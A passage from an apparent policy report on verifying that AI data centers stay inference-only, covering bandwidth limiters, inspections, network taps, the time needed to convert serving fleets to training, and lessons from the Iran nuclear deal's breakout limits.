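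Lucid Computing's limit would probably not slow such a run either, but its design has two other defenses. The first is limited memory. The company wants to prevent the training of models with 60 trillion weights, about ten times larger than today's. It estimates that such a model's training state would need at least 480 TB, while a pod has 13.5 TB of fast memory. The second defense is a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. The pods can't contact each other directly, so it would be difficult to pass data from one stage of a model to the next. Lucid Computing estimates that training would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. This figure comes from an analysis generated by Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has tested it. The company acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than today's largest. A model like Llama 3.1 405B would fit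 in one pod with its whole training state, so only the router would hinder its training.

The design also requires more of the operator than a simple speed limit does. A pod could answer requests but could not search the web, run code or contact other services. To use a tool, a model would have to send a request to software outside the pod, which would return the result as a new prompt. Lucid Computing expects this to be fairly easy for ordinary text services but disruptive for research.

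### What a verifier has to establish

A verifier needs to know which chips are present, which links connect them, whether the limiter works, and whether anyone has changed anything since the last visit.

The verifier can count the chips in a declared data center and compare their serial numbers with the operator's list, but this won't find chips hidden elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic, does not cover undeclared chips. The share of chips that are undeclared also determines how strict a limit is worth having. If one chip in a thousand is undeclared and has fast links, slowing training on the declared chips more than a thousandfold achieves little, because the hidden chips could then do more training than all the rest.

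To check the links, inspectors have to look inside the servers as well as follow the cables. Lucid Computing wants them to open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Data centers usually have separate networks for traffic between chips, for users and storage, and for management. Any of these networks that enters a pod has to pass through the limiter or be removed.

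The limiter itself is easy to test. An inspector could send a 1 GB file into the pod and time the transfer, which should take more than two hours at 125 KB/s.

The last question is the hardest because it concerns the time when nobody was there to observe. The available checks differ in how much of that time they cover and how much they reveal.

| Check | What it can establish | Maturity | What the verifier learns |
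|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Which chips and cables are present that day | Long used in arms control | Type, number and layout of the equipment |
| Cameras | Whether anyone touched visible equipment between visits | Long used in arms control | Layout and staff movements |
| Seals | Whether anyone opened a door, cover or port | Long used in arms control | Almost nothing |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Whether anyone reached the parts inside | Proposed for AI servers | Very little |
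| Link encryption | Which chips can exchange data | Partly available in current chips | Identity and grouping of the chips |
| Network taps | What data crossed a link | Pilot projects | From fingerprints of the data to its full content |

### Inspections, cameras and seals

Inspectors don't need to open every pod, because a large training run needs many of them. Suppose a data center has 1,000 pods of 128 chips, and the operator has restored the fast links of 128 pods, enough for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If the inspectors open 25 pods at random, the chance that they find at least one of the altered pods is:

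1 − (1 − 0.128)²⁵ ≈ 97 percent

This assumes that they would recognize an altered pod when they saw one. A run on only a few pods would be much harder to find, but also much slower.

Long violations are also easier to catch than short ones. If inspectors arrive at random times, on average every 30 days, the chance that no visit falls within a violation of t days is e^(−t/30). This is about 5 percent for a three-month training run, but 72 percent for a ten-day violation. Cameras can cover the time between visits if they have a clear view of the equipment and someone reviews the recordings, but they can't show what happens inside a closed server.

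An inspection shows only the current state of the equipment, so an operator who had reconnected the fast cables and removed them again would pass. A seal is a tag or coating that is visibly damaged if someone opens what it protects. A broken seal would show that someone had opened the equipment, but not what they did. Staff also have to open servers to replace broken chips and cables, so the agreement would need a procedure for repairs. Otherwise, inspectors would find broken seals on every visit and be unable to tell repairs from violations.

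Seals are only one layer of defense against counterfeits and tampering in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wrote as a working paper. Cankaya is just as cautious about secret keys in chips and methods that identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences.

### Enclosures and encrypted links

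An enclosure acts as a seal around a whole server. It can be tamper-evident, so that a break-in shows, or tamper-proof, meaning it is supposed to keep intruders out. Lucid Computing's design includes custom enclosures, cameras, random inspections and measures against wireless links, but leaves the details of physical security for later work. The enclosure would have to let in power and cooling and allow repairs. It would reveal little to the verifier, but the operator would have to accept someone else's equipment around its most valuable machines.

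Link encryption lets the chips provide some of the evidence, because an extra cable would be of little use without the right keys. O'Gara and colleagues describe a related use in which the hardware confirms how a cluster is connected. The verifier would receive a signed list of the chips in each group without having to see the code or the weights. Like fixed sets, this would probably require new circuits for the fastest links.

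This evidence depends on trust in whoever made the chips and issued the keys. To accept signed statements from Nvidia chips in American data centers, China would need to believe that neither Nvidia nor the US government could forge them. A camera or limiter supplied by China would avoid this problem, but the United States would then worry about what else the device might record or transmit.

### Network taps

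A network tap copies the data passing over a link, so a verifier can check what was sent, while a limiter measures only how much. To save space and protect secrets, a device can store a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The verifier then picks some messages at random, and a separate computer reruns the same requests on the same model. If the hashes of the new answers match the stored ones, those messages were inference. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this kind of boundary a "digital perimeter", and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* builds on the idea.

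Taps with recomputation can give stronger evidence than a speed limit, as Lucid Computing acknowledges about its own design. They could detect training that used very little bandwidth and show which model was running. But someone has to rerun the requests with the real weights and the users' real prompts, and the developer has to make the model's output reproducible. Cankaya's working paper proposes doing the rerun in rooms with no outside connection. An AI company would still have to trust the arrangement with its most valuable secrets, which a limiter does not need to read.

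Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests whether a device can fingerprint traffic fast enough for a modern data center. On a 400 Gb/s link, up to 595 million packets can arrive each second. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or longer, which are more realistic, but not with very short ones. A data processing unit (DPU) reached only about 162 Gb/s. Using a whole server for every link would be impractical in a data center with more than 10,000 links, so Amodo Design expects some plans will need custom chips.

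Making the copy also presents problems. Fast links carry data as light, and a tap diverts some of that light. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as unresolved whether the remaining signal would need amplification and whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps in time.

Limits on links would make taps much more practical. At 125 KB/s, a pod could receive at most about 4 TB in a year, which fits on a single hard disk, and a cheap computer could fingerprint all of it. A regulator could start with limiters and later add taps at the same points. Lucid Computing presents its design as a first phase of this kind.

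Taps can't show what the chips hold in memory, such as the results of training inside a pod. *Memory Wipes*, a performance analysis published by samdorey, describes a check in which the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. The operator can return them all only by storing them, which leaves no room for anything else, though in practice a small amount of memory may escape the wipe. The wipe is meant to take minutes rather than hours or days. With a 1 Mb/s limit, even a compressed exchange of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B would take 18 hours. If the verifier wiped every pod twice a day and then let it reload only an approved model, the wipes would erase the training results before the pods could finish sharing them.

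Both companies have started larger trials. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot with taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and Lucid Computing's testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. This should provide better evidence than the July prototype, because that prototype's designers chose the attack themselves.

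### Permanent and removable limits

What a verifier has to check depends on whether the operator can remove the limit. With the HC1, the chip that has one model's weights built into its circuits, the verifier mostly has to confirm that each chip is genuine and that no other chips are present. What happens between visits matters less. But looking at a finished chip doesn't show what its circuits do, so the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer, or take some chips apart and compare them with the published design. A fixed set of chips would also need fewer visits than a removable limiter, but only if its keys and protected circuits were secure.

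A removable limiter is much easier to understand. Inspectors can test it in an afternoon, and each side can supply its own. But the verifier has to keep monitoring for as long as the agreement lasts, and each inspection becomes less informative as time passes. The operator also has to keep accommodating visits, cameras and supervised repairs.

If a government expelled the inspectors, a removable limiter would no longer be evidence that the cluster was inference-only, and the other side would have to assume that the operator was already reconnecting the cables. The remaining protection would depend on how long it took to convert the cluster for training.

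## How fast a serving fleet can be turned to training

Companies that serve AI models on ordinary GPUs can switch those GPUs to training within minutes, and some do so every night. Other fleets would first need new network equipment or new chips. Conversion time is the time an operator needs to make a permitted fleet fit for a forbidden training run. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is conversion time plus the time needed to complete the run. Other governments would have at most that long to notice and respond.

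### Lending chips between serving and training

Demand for online services follows a daily cycle, so a fleet large enough for the busiest hour has idle chips at other times. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an early 2025 overview of its serving system, reports that all the servers ran inference during the busiest daytime hours. At night, DeepSeek kept fewer on inference and used the rest for research and training.

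On the February day that DeepSeek reported, it used 2,224 H800s to answer users at the peak and about 410 fewer on average, which left about 9,800 GPU-hours spare that day. At that rate, DeepSeek would need a little over nine months to accumulate the 2.788 million GPU-hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists for training the model. If DeepSeek had stopped serving altogether, the 2,224 chips could have done the same training in 52 days.

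DeepSeek could switch so easily because it served and trained on the same kind of chip, with the same 8-bit and 16-bit number formats. Its serving system also needed fast links between servers. Each prefill group spanned four servers and each decode group 18, or 144 chips, which is too many for the 128-chip pods that Scher and Thiergart propose.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a harder problem, because it kept its training and inference chips in separate clusters. It trained mainly on Nvidia V100s and served on T4s, which are much weaker. During one week in 2020, the share of its inference GPUs in use ranged from 42 percent before dawn to 95 percent at the peak. Training jobs, meanwhile, waited about 50 minutes on average to start. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Aryl*, designed a scheduler that lends idle inference servers to training jobs, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2023),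 in *Lyra*, published the final version. It works in three steps:

1. The inference cluster forecasts its demand for the next five minutes and decides how many servers it can spare. It always keeps 2 percent of its capacity in reserve.
2. The scheduler adds the spare servers to the list of machines that training jobs may use. It lends only whole servers, and only within one data center, where the links are fast.
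3. When demand rises, the scheduler takes servers back. It first shrinks the jobs that can continue on fewer chips, and then chooses servers whose return will interrupt as few jobs as possible.

Li and colleagues simulated the scheduler with 15 days of records from 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 inference GPUs. The average wait fell from 51 minutes to 34, and the average time from submitting a job to finishing it fell from 4.6 hours to 3.1. The share of all GPUs in use rose from 52 to 65 percent. Lending alone would have cut the wait to 37 minutes, and the rest of the gain came from letting some jobs change how many GPUs they used while running. In a test on 64 real GPUs, the scheduler interrupted about 9 percent of jobs, delaying each by about a minute.

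Most of these jobs were tiny by today's standards, and only about a fifth of them could run on any type of GPU. A large pre-training run is a worse fit for borrowed servers, because one missing chip can stall thousands of others.

More recent systems switch faster, but they lend GPUs mostly to other inference work. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, that keeps an idle model's weights in the server's ordinary memory. It can free the GPUs in about one second and restore the model in about four, while a fresh start takes more than four minutes. Using a week of records from 1,100 H20s that served rarely used models, Shi and colleagues calculated that the company could lend up to 38 percent of the GPU time. But the original service would reclaim each GPU about 99 times a day. Batch jobs and the rollouts used in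 reinforcement learning can tolerate these interruptions far better than pre-training can.

*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a system that generates rollouts on the same GPUs that are answering users, without waiting for them to become idle. When the researchers replayed a day of real traffic on eight H800s, the serving model used only 18.9 percent of the chips' computing capacity on average. Using the rest made reinforcement learning 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than on a fixed set of chips, and users' answers still arrived on time.

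American companies have published less about this. A source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) said that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand to save money. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies.

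### Conversion times for three kinds of fleet

The time needed to convert a fleet depends on what the fleet lacks. The table gives rough estimates for 100,000 chips in buildings that already have power and cooling.

| Fleet | What the operator must do | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully networked | Stop serving and start the training software | Hours to a few days |
| No fast scale-out network, parts in storage | Install switches and cables | 1 to 2 months |
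| No fast scale-out network, parts not yet bought | Order, then install | 3 to 8 months |
| Chips poor at training, replacements available | Replace the servers and the network | 3 to 9 months |
| Chips poor at training, replacements not yet made | Wait for production, then replace | A year or more |

**Fully networked fleets.** A single server switches jobs in seconds or minutes, so most of the estimated time is for testing the chips and links and getting a very large job to run. An inexperienced operator would need longer. Meta (2025) recalls that when it began training large language models, it took a few weeks to go from jobs on 128 GPUs to jobs on 4,000. Failures kept stopping the larger jobs, and Meta and its partners eventually cut the rate of these interruptions by a factor of about 50.

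Pods behind a removable limiter also belong in this group if the fast network is still in place. At 400 Gb/s, the faster setting in Scher and Thiergart's design, pods of 128 H100s could exchange a full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B about once every three steps. Low-communication training requires far less frequent exchanges.

**Fleets without a fast network.** A full-speed network for 100,000 chips would have three layers of switches and about one cable per chip in each layer. With 128-port switches, the operator would need about 3,900 switches, 300,000 cables and up to 600,000 optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back. If each technician can lay, connect and test 50 cables a day, a crew of 200 would take a month. The table allows up to another month for finding faults, and two to six months for delivery if the parts are not in storage. These rates and delivery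 times are assumptions, and a shortage of optical modules could make the wait longer.

The operator could also build a smaller network. Two layers of the same switches can join 8,192 chips with about 16,400 cables, which the crew could install in two days. Twelve such groups would include almost the whole fleet, and they could train one model together over slower links by using low-communication training.

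**Fleets of chips that are poor at training.** The closest documented case is a cluster of 129,000 H100s that Meta built by emptying five active data centers. Meta says this took "a matter of months". VAST Data, a storage company that reported on a talk by a Meta executive, says that workers moved thousands of racks and that Meta designed new robots and packaging to speed up the work and rebuilt the networks between the buildings. Meta already had the buildings and was a major buyer of H100s. A government that had to make 100,000 new chips, or obtain them in secret, would probably need much longer.

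### The breakout calculation

Breakout time can be estimated with this formula:

breakout time = conversion time + training FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilization)

Take a fleet equal to 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, about what Meta and DeepSeek achieved, the fleet performs:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

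A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2.6 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 290 days. The next table adds three conversion times, chosen from the estimated ranges.

| Conversion time | Breakout time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Conversion's share | Breakout time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Conversion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (fully networked) | 30 days | 3% | 294 days | 0.3% |
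| 90 days (network to install) | 119 days | 75% | 383 days | 24% |
| 365 days (chips to replace) | 394 days | 93% | 658 days | 56% |

For a fully networked fleet, conversion time is negligible and the size of the fleet matters most. Even a modest error in the assumed utilization would change the length of a training run by more than the day spent on conversion. At 20 percent utilization, for example, the smaller run would take 59 days instead of 29.

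If the network is missing, conversion takes up most of the breakout time for the smaller run but only a quarter for the larger one. Its share will rise as fleets grow. A fleet equal to a million H100s could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, so a three-month conversion would cause most of the delay. A treaty that let serving capacity keep growing would therefore depend increasingly on how hard the fleet was to convert.

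The formula overstates breakout time if the operator can start training before the conversion is finished. Suppose that chips become available at a steady rate over a conversion lasting C days, and that the run would take D days on the full fleet. By the end of the conversion, the operator has done as much training as the full fleet could do in C/2 days. The total is therefore:

C/2 + D, if D is at least C/2

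√(2 × C × D), if D is less than C/2

If the conversion took 90 days, the smaller run would finish after about 73 days instead of 119, and the larger one after about 338 instead of 383. This assumes that the run can add new chips as they arrive. Groups could join and leave during the training of Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, though that run was on a far smaller scale.

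An operator with slow chips might train on them instead of replacing them. A fleet of 100,000 H20s could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 196 days at the same utilization. Replacing them with H100s would save time only if the new chips were ready within about 166 days. For 10²⁷ FLOP, the H20s would need more than five years, so replacing them would save time even if the H100s took up to four and a half years to be ready. Slow chips therefore hinder very large runs more than moderately large ones.

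The calculation also assumes that the operator stops serving users. DeepSeek's average use of its servers was 18 percent below the peak, and about 35 percent of ByteDance's inference GPUs were idle on average. With a fleet of 100,000 H100s, using only that much spare capacity would make the smaller run take 84 to 159 days, before any losses from interruptions. The larger run would take between two and four and a half years. An operator could therefore choose a slower breakout to keep its service running normally.

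### What a verifier could see

The signs of a conversion depend on how much physical work it requires.

| Sign | Fully networked | Network to install | Chips to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | None | Thousands of switches, hundreds of thousands of cables | The same, plus about 12,500 eight-chip servers |
| Work on site | None | Cabling in every row of racks | Racks moving in and out, perhaps new power and cooling |
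| Machines offline | None, or only briefly | Parts of the fleet in turn | Whole buildings in turn |
| People who would know | A small team of engineers | Hundreds of technicians and suppliers | Probably more than a thousand people |

Deliveries and construction are the most useful signs because they would appear before large-scale training began. A verifier who tracked sales of switches and optical modules might notice an order of this size before the parts reached the site. An operator that had kept the old network in storage, however, would not need to order one. An agreement could therefore require operators to remove, sell or destroy the equipment instead of only unplugging it. Conversions that involve many people are also harder to keep secret, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective.

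Problems for users are weaker evidence of a switch to training, because a company with spare capacity can hide even a very large rebuild. Customers would notice at once if an operator moved its whole fleet. According to Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, the Meta executive Yee Jiun Song said the company had to shut down data centers that were serving live traffic without causing "any user-perceived outages".

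Service also gets worse for innocent reasons. The Information reported in 2026 that Anthropic's products had become less reliable because its server capacity was not keeping up with demand, and Axios mentions that the company limited use during peak hours. To an outsider, this would look much like a company quietly moving some of its chips to training. A verifier would need to compare the number of chips in service with the number of requests rather than rely on user complaints.

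Some chips could leave service without affecting users. Shi and colleagues began with about 4,000 GPUs assigned to Ant Group's least-used models. About 3,000 of them were receiving no real requests, and the company kept their models loaded for later tests or in case it needed to return to an older version. A count of chips assigned to inference may therefore greatly overstate how many are serving requests.

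Operators could also free their own chips for training by moving their users to chips rented from another company. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes agreements from May 2026 under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centers. The capacity was due to build up over two months, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Under such terms, the owner of the rented chips could also take them back for its own training within three months, about as fast as some of the physical conversions above.

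Electricity use is another possible clue, because a training run draws high power day and night while serving follows demand. But operators also fill quiet hours with batch jobs and rollouts, which can keep power use high when demand is low. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power readings what chips were doing if a government were trying to hide it.

Physical inspections would help most with fleets that lack a fast network. Inspectors who came at random about once a month would very probably visit at least once during 90 days of cabling. If a fully networked fleet had started training the night before, inspectors would find the same chips and cables as on every earlier visit.

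## Nuclear precedents: Iran's centrifuge cascades and the Arak reactor

Nuclear negotiators have faced a similar problem for decades, because the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its centrifuges and redesign its reactor at Arak in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. At the time, American officials thought Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in two to three months and wanted to lengthen that time to at least a year.

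### How a cascade works

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically to less than 5 percent for power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons.

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, which leaves a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the center. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them with pipes into a cascade. Each stage sends enriched gas to the next stage and depleted gas back to the previous one.

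A centrifuge's design does not set the final enrichment level. An operator who wants weapons material can feed the product of one cascade into another, or rearrange the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages.

### How much of the work is done at 3.67 percent

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

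P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. V is a standard function that gives more value to purer mixtures. Because no uranium disappears, the other two amounts follow from the product:

F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t)

T = F − P

The table assumes that natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, that the waste always contains 0.3 percent, and that the product is 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

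| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 69 units | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 units | 98% |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes almost two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Most of the work goes into removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 comes out early. The exact share of the work depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. If the operator enriched the 3.67 percent material further and left as much uranium-235 in the waste as natural uranium contains, the share would be 73 percent.

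Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that one weapon needs about 27 kg of enriched uranium. The formula gives about 5,200 units of work to produce that much from natural uranium, close to Heinonen's figure of about 5,000.

### The limits of 2015

The deal's nuclear limits are in EEAS's *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service.

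| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s, Iran's oldest type | 10 years |
| Cascade layout | At most 30 cascades, in their existing configurations | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows (key centrifuge parts) | Inspectors count and monitor them | 20 years |

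Iran had to remove its surplus centrifuges along with their pipes, valves and power equipment, and store it all in a hall at Natanz under continuous monitoring. At Fordow, an underground site where the deal banned enrichment, it had to remove pipes that could link some of the remaining cascades in tandem. It also had to disable one test cascade by taking out the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. Iran could still test small cascades of newer centrifuges, but only with welded pipes that remixed the enriched and depleted gas so that no enriched uranium accumulated.

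The rules also let Iran replace a failed centrifuge with one of the same type from the monitored store, but only after inspectors had confirmed the failure. An agreement on AI clusters could use the same procedure for broken chips and cables.

### From a few months to a year

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* reports official American estimates of how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon: two to three months before the deal and one year under it. The simple calculation in the table comes close to both. It assumes that each IR-1 centrifuge does 0.85 separative work units a year and that a weapon needs 27 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. According to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges before the deal, of which about 9,900 were enriching uranium, and 7.6 tons of low-enriched UF6.

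| | 9,900 IR-1s | 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Ample stock at 3.67% | 2.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67% | 6.1 months | 11.9 months |

Neither the stockpile limit nor the centrifuge limit would have been enough alone. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, only 28 percent of what one bomb would need at that enrichment level, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that, with the same stockpile, breaking out in four weeks would take about 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges, 13 times the permitted number.

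Critics doubted that Iran would leave its stored centrifuges unused, and one of them, Kuperman, called the assumption "laughable". A post from the think tank Brookings agreed that Iran would use them, but said that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines would take considerable time. The official estimate relied partly on that delay, much as an AI treaty would rely on the time needed to reinstall switches and cables.

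The one-year breakout time was meant to give other governments time to respond, according to a former White House official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). It was not an estimate of when Iran would have a usable weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that turning the enriched uranium gas into a weapon would take several more months or longer, and that a country was unlikely to break out to build only one bomb.

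The calculation also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although American officials had long thought it was more likely to use a secret one. The deal therefore had inspectors track centrifuge parts and uranium ore as well as the plants. If inspectors wanted to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, the dispute process could take up to 24 days.

### Arak and the reactors promised to North Korea

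Reactors are another source of bomb material. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a country can extract from the spent fuel by chemical reprocessing. Weapons designers prefer plutonium that is mostly plutonium-239, but the share of other plutonium isotopes grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak used heavy water and natural uranium. At its planned power of 40 megawatts, it would have made 6 to 8 kg of plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The deal halved the power and changed the fuel to uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent. The Belfer Center expected the new design to make just over 1 kg of plutonium a year, in a form less suited to weapons. Once the reactor had run and become highly radioactive, switching back to the original design would have required a new core and taken 1.5 to 2.5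 years of visible work.

As further protection beyond the reactor's new design, Iran agreed to send all of Arak's spent fuel abroad and not to reprocess any for 15 years. It also had to fill the old reactor vessel with concrete, but in 2019 the head of its atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes. The new reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed the site in June 2025, so its resistance to misuse was never tested in operation.

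In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two light-water reactors with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts. These reactors use ordinary water and enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import. They also have to shut down for refueling, which inspectors can easily notice, whereas operators can refuel some other designs while they are running.

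But light-water reactors can also make bomb material. The Belfer Center notes that Iran's light-water reactor at Bushehr makes about 200 kg of plutonium a year, at least 25 times as much as the original Arak design would have. This plutonium is lower quality, but countries can still build weapons from it with a more sophisticated design. The main safeguards at Bushehr are inspections and an agreement to return the spent fuel to Russia.

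Specialists therefore treat proliferation resistance as a matter of degree. The IAEA uses the term for characteristics of a nuclear energy system that make it harder for a state to divert material or misuse technology to make weapons. It distinguishes design features from outside measures such as inspections, and expects a system to need both. A proliferation-resistant reactor makes misuse slower, more difficult or easier to detect, but doesn't rule it out.

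The North Korean agreement collapsed after the United States accused the country in 2002 of running a secret enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and restarted its frozen reactor about two months later. The consortium building the light-water reactors never finished them, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### After the American withdrawal

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran deal. Iran kept to the main limits until July 2019, when the IAEA began to find violations. In April 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent. American officials estimated in March 2022 that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in as little as a week, and in May 2025 that it would "probably" need less than a week.

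By the formula, Iran would need only about 120 separative work units to enrich enough of its 60 percent stock for one bomb. Even the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges the deal allowed could do that in about ten days, and Iran had better centrifuges by then.

Returning to the nuclear deal would not have restored the full year of breakout time. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials attributed this to what Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* explains that Iran could dilute its uranium and remove its machines, but would keep the knowledge.

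Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The return of UN sanctions that autumn effectively ended the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A memorandum in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The 60-day period for negotiating a nuclear agreement ended in August without one.

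Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. Inspectors also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the strikes began (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

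By mid-November 2026, Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and talks were deadlocked. Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) quotes Iran as arguing that inspections would help its enemies plan another attack. A government could raise the same objection to inspectors who map the power supplies and layout of its data centers.

### Comparing the limits with those on AI clusters

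The pipes between Iran's centrifuges and the cables between AI chips both determine whether separate machines can work on one large task. In either case, an operator who keeps the parts nearby can reconnect the machines. The table compares some nuclear limits with the earlier estimates for converting 100,000 AI chips.

| Nuclear limit | Time to undo | Closest AI limit | Estimated time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
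| North Korea's frozen reactor | About 2 months | Removable limiter, fast network in place | Hours to a few days |
| Iran's stored centrifuges and pipes | Considerable, no agreed figure | Fast network removed but stored nearby | 1 to 2 months |
| Redesigned Arak core | 1.5 to 2.5 years, once the reactor had run | Chips poor at training | 3 to 9 months, or longer if replacements must be made |

A limit on the number of centrifuges works only if each machine's output stays about the same. The Iran deal therefore specified the IR-1 and restricted work on better models. The Washington Institute considered research on advanced centrifuges perhaps the most important threat to a one-year margin. A limit on the number of chips in a pod would likewise become less effective as each chip became more powerful. A treaty could limit total computing power instead, much as negotiators used separative work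 to compare centrifuges.

Counting centrifuge parts also resembles tracking AI chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because only a few companies make the chips and because distant sites can train a model together.

Like the cap on enrichment, a cap on training FLOP limits how much progress permitted work can make toward a forbidden product. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If a developer could continue training that model without losing efficiency, about 38 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would already be done. The saving would probably be smaller if the developer wanted a model of a different size or design.

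Inference chips resemble light-water reactors in being less suited to the forbidden use, but a large number of them, such as a million Nvidia H20s, can still be a threat. Taalas's HC1 has one model's weights built into its circuits. This is a much stronger barrier than the Arak redesign, because changing the chip's software, the equivalent of changing a reactor's fuel, would not let it train a new model.

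Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys environmental and arms control treaties, including nuclear ones, and finds that they mainly specify how a country can leave, not when the limits have served their purpose. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center took about that long. But a fully networked fleet of 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month, so the notice would help only if the departing country kept to the limits until the notice period ended.

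### Where the comparison fails

The limit on Iran's uranium stockpile, which did much to lengthen its breakout time, has no close equivalent in AI. Inspectors can weigh, sample and seal uranium. Iran would have needed hundreds of kilograms of low-enriched uranium for one bomb, and traces at undeclared sites led to years of investigation. A model's weights are data that fit on one hard disk, and anyone who has them can copy them.

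Better training software can also shorten breakout time for AI without any new hardware. In enrichment, a given amount of separative work produces the same amount of enriched uranium today as in 2015. To benefit from a better centrifuge, Iran had to build new machines, which inspectors could count. A developer can use a better training method on existing chips without any visible change. If the method halves the computation needed to train a model, it halves the training part of breakout time. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms and distributed training among the main difficulties of verification.

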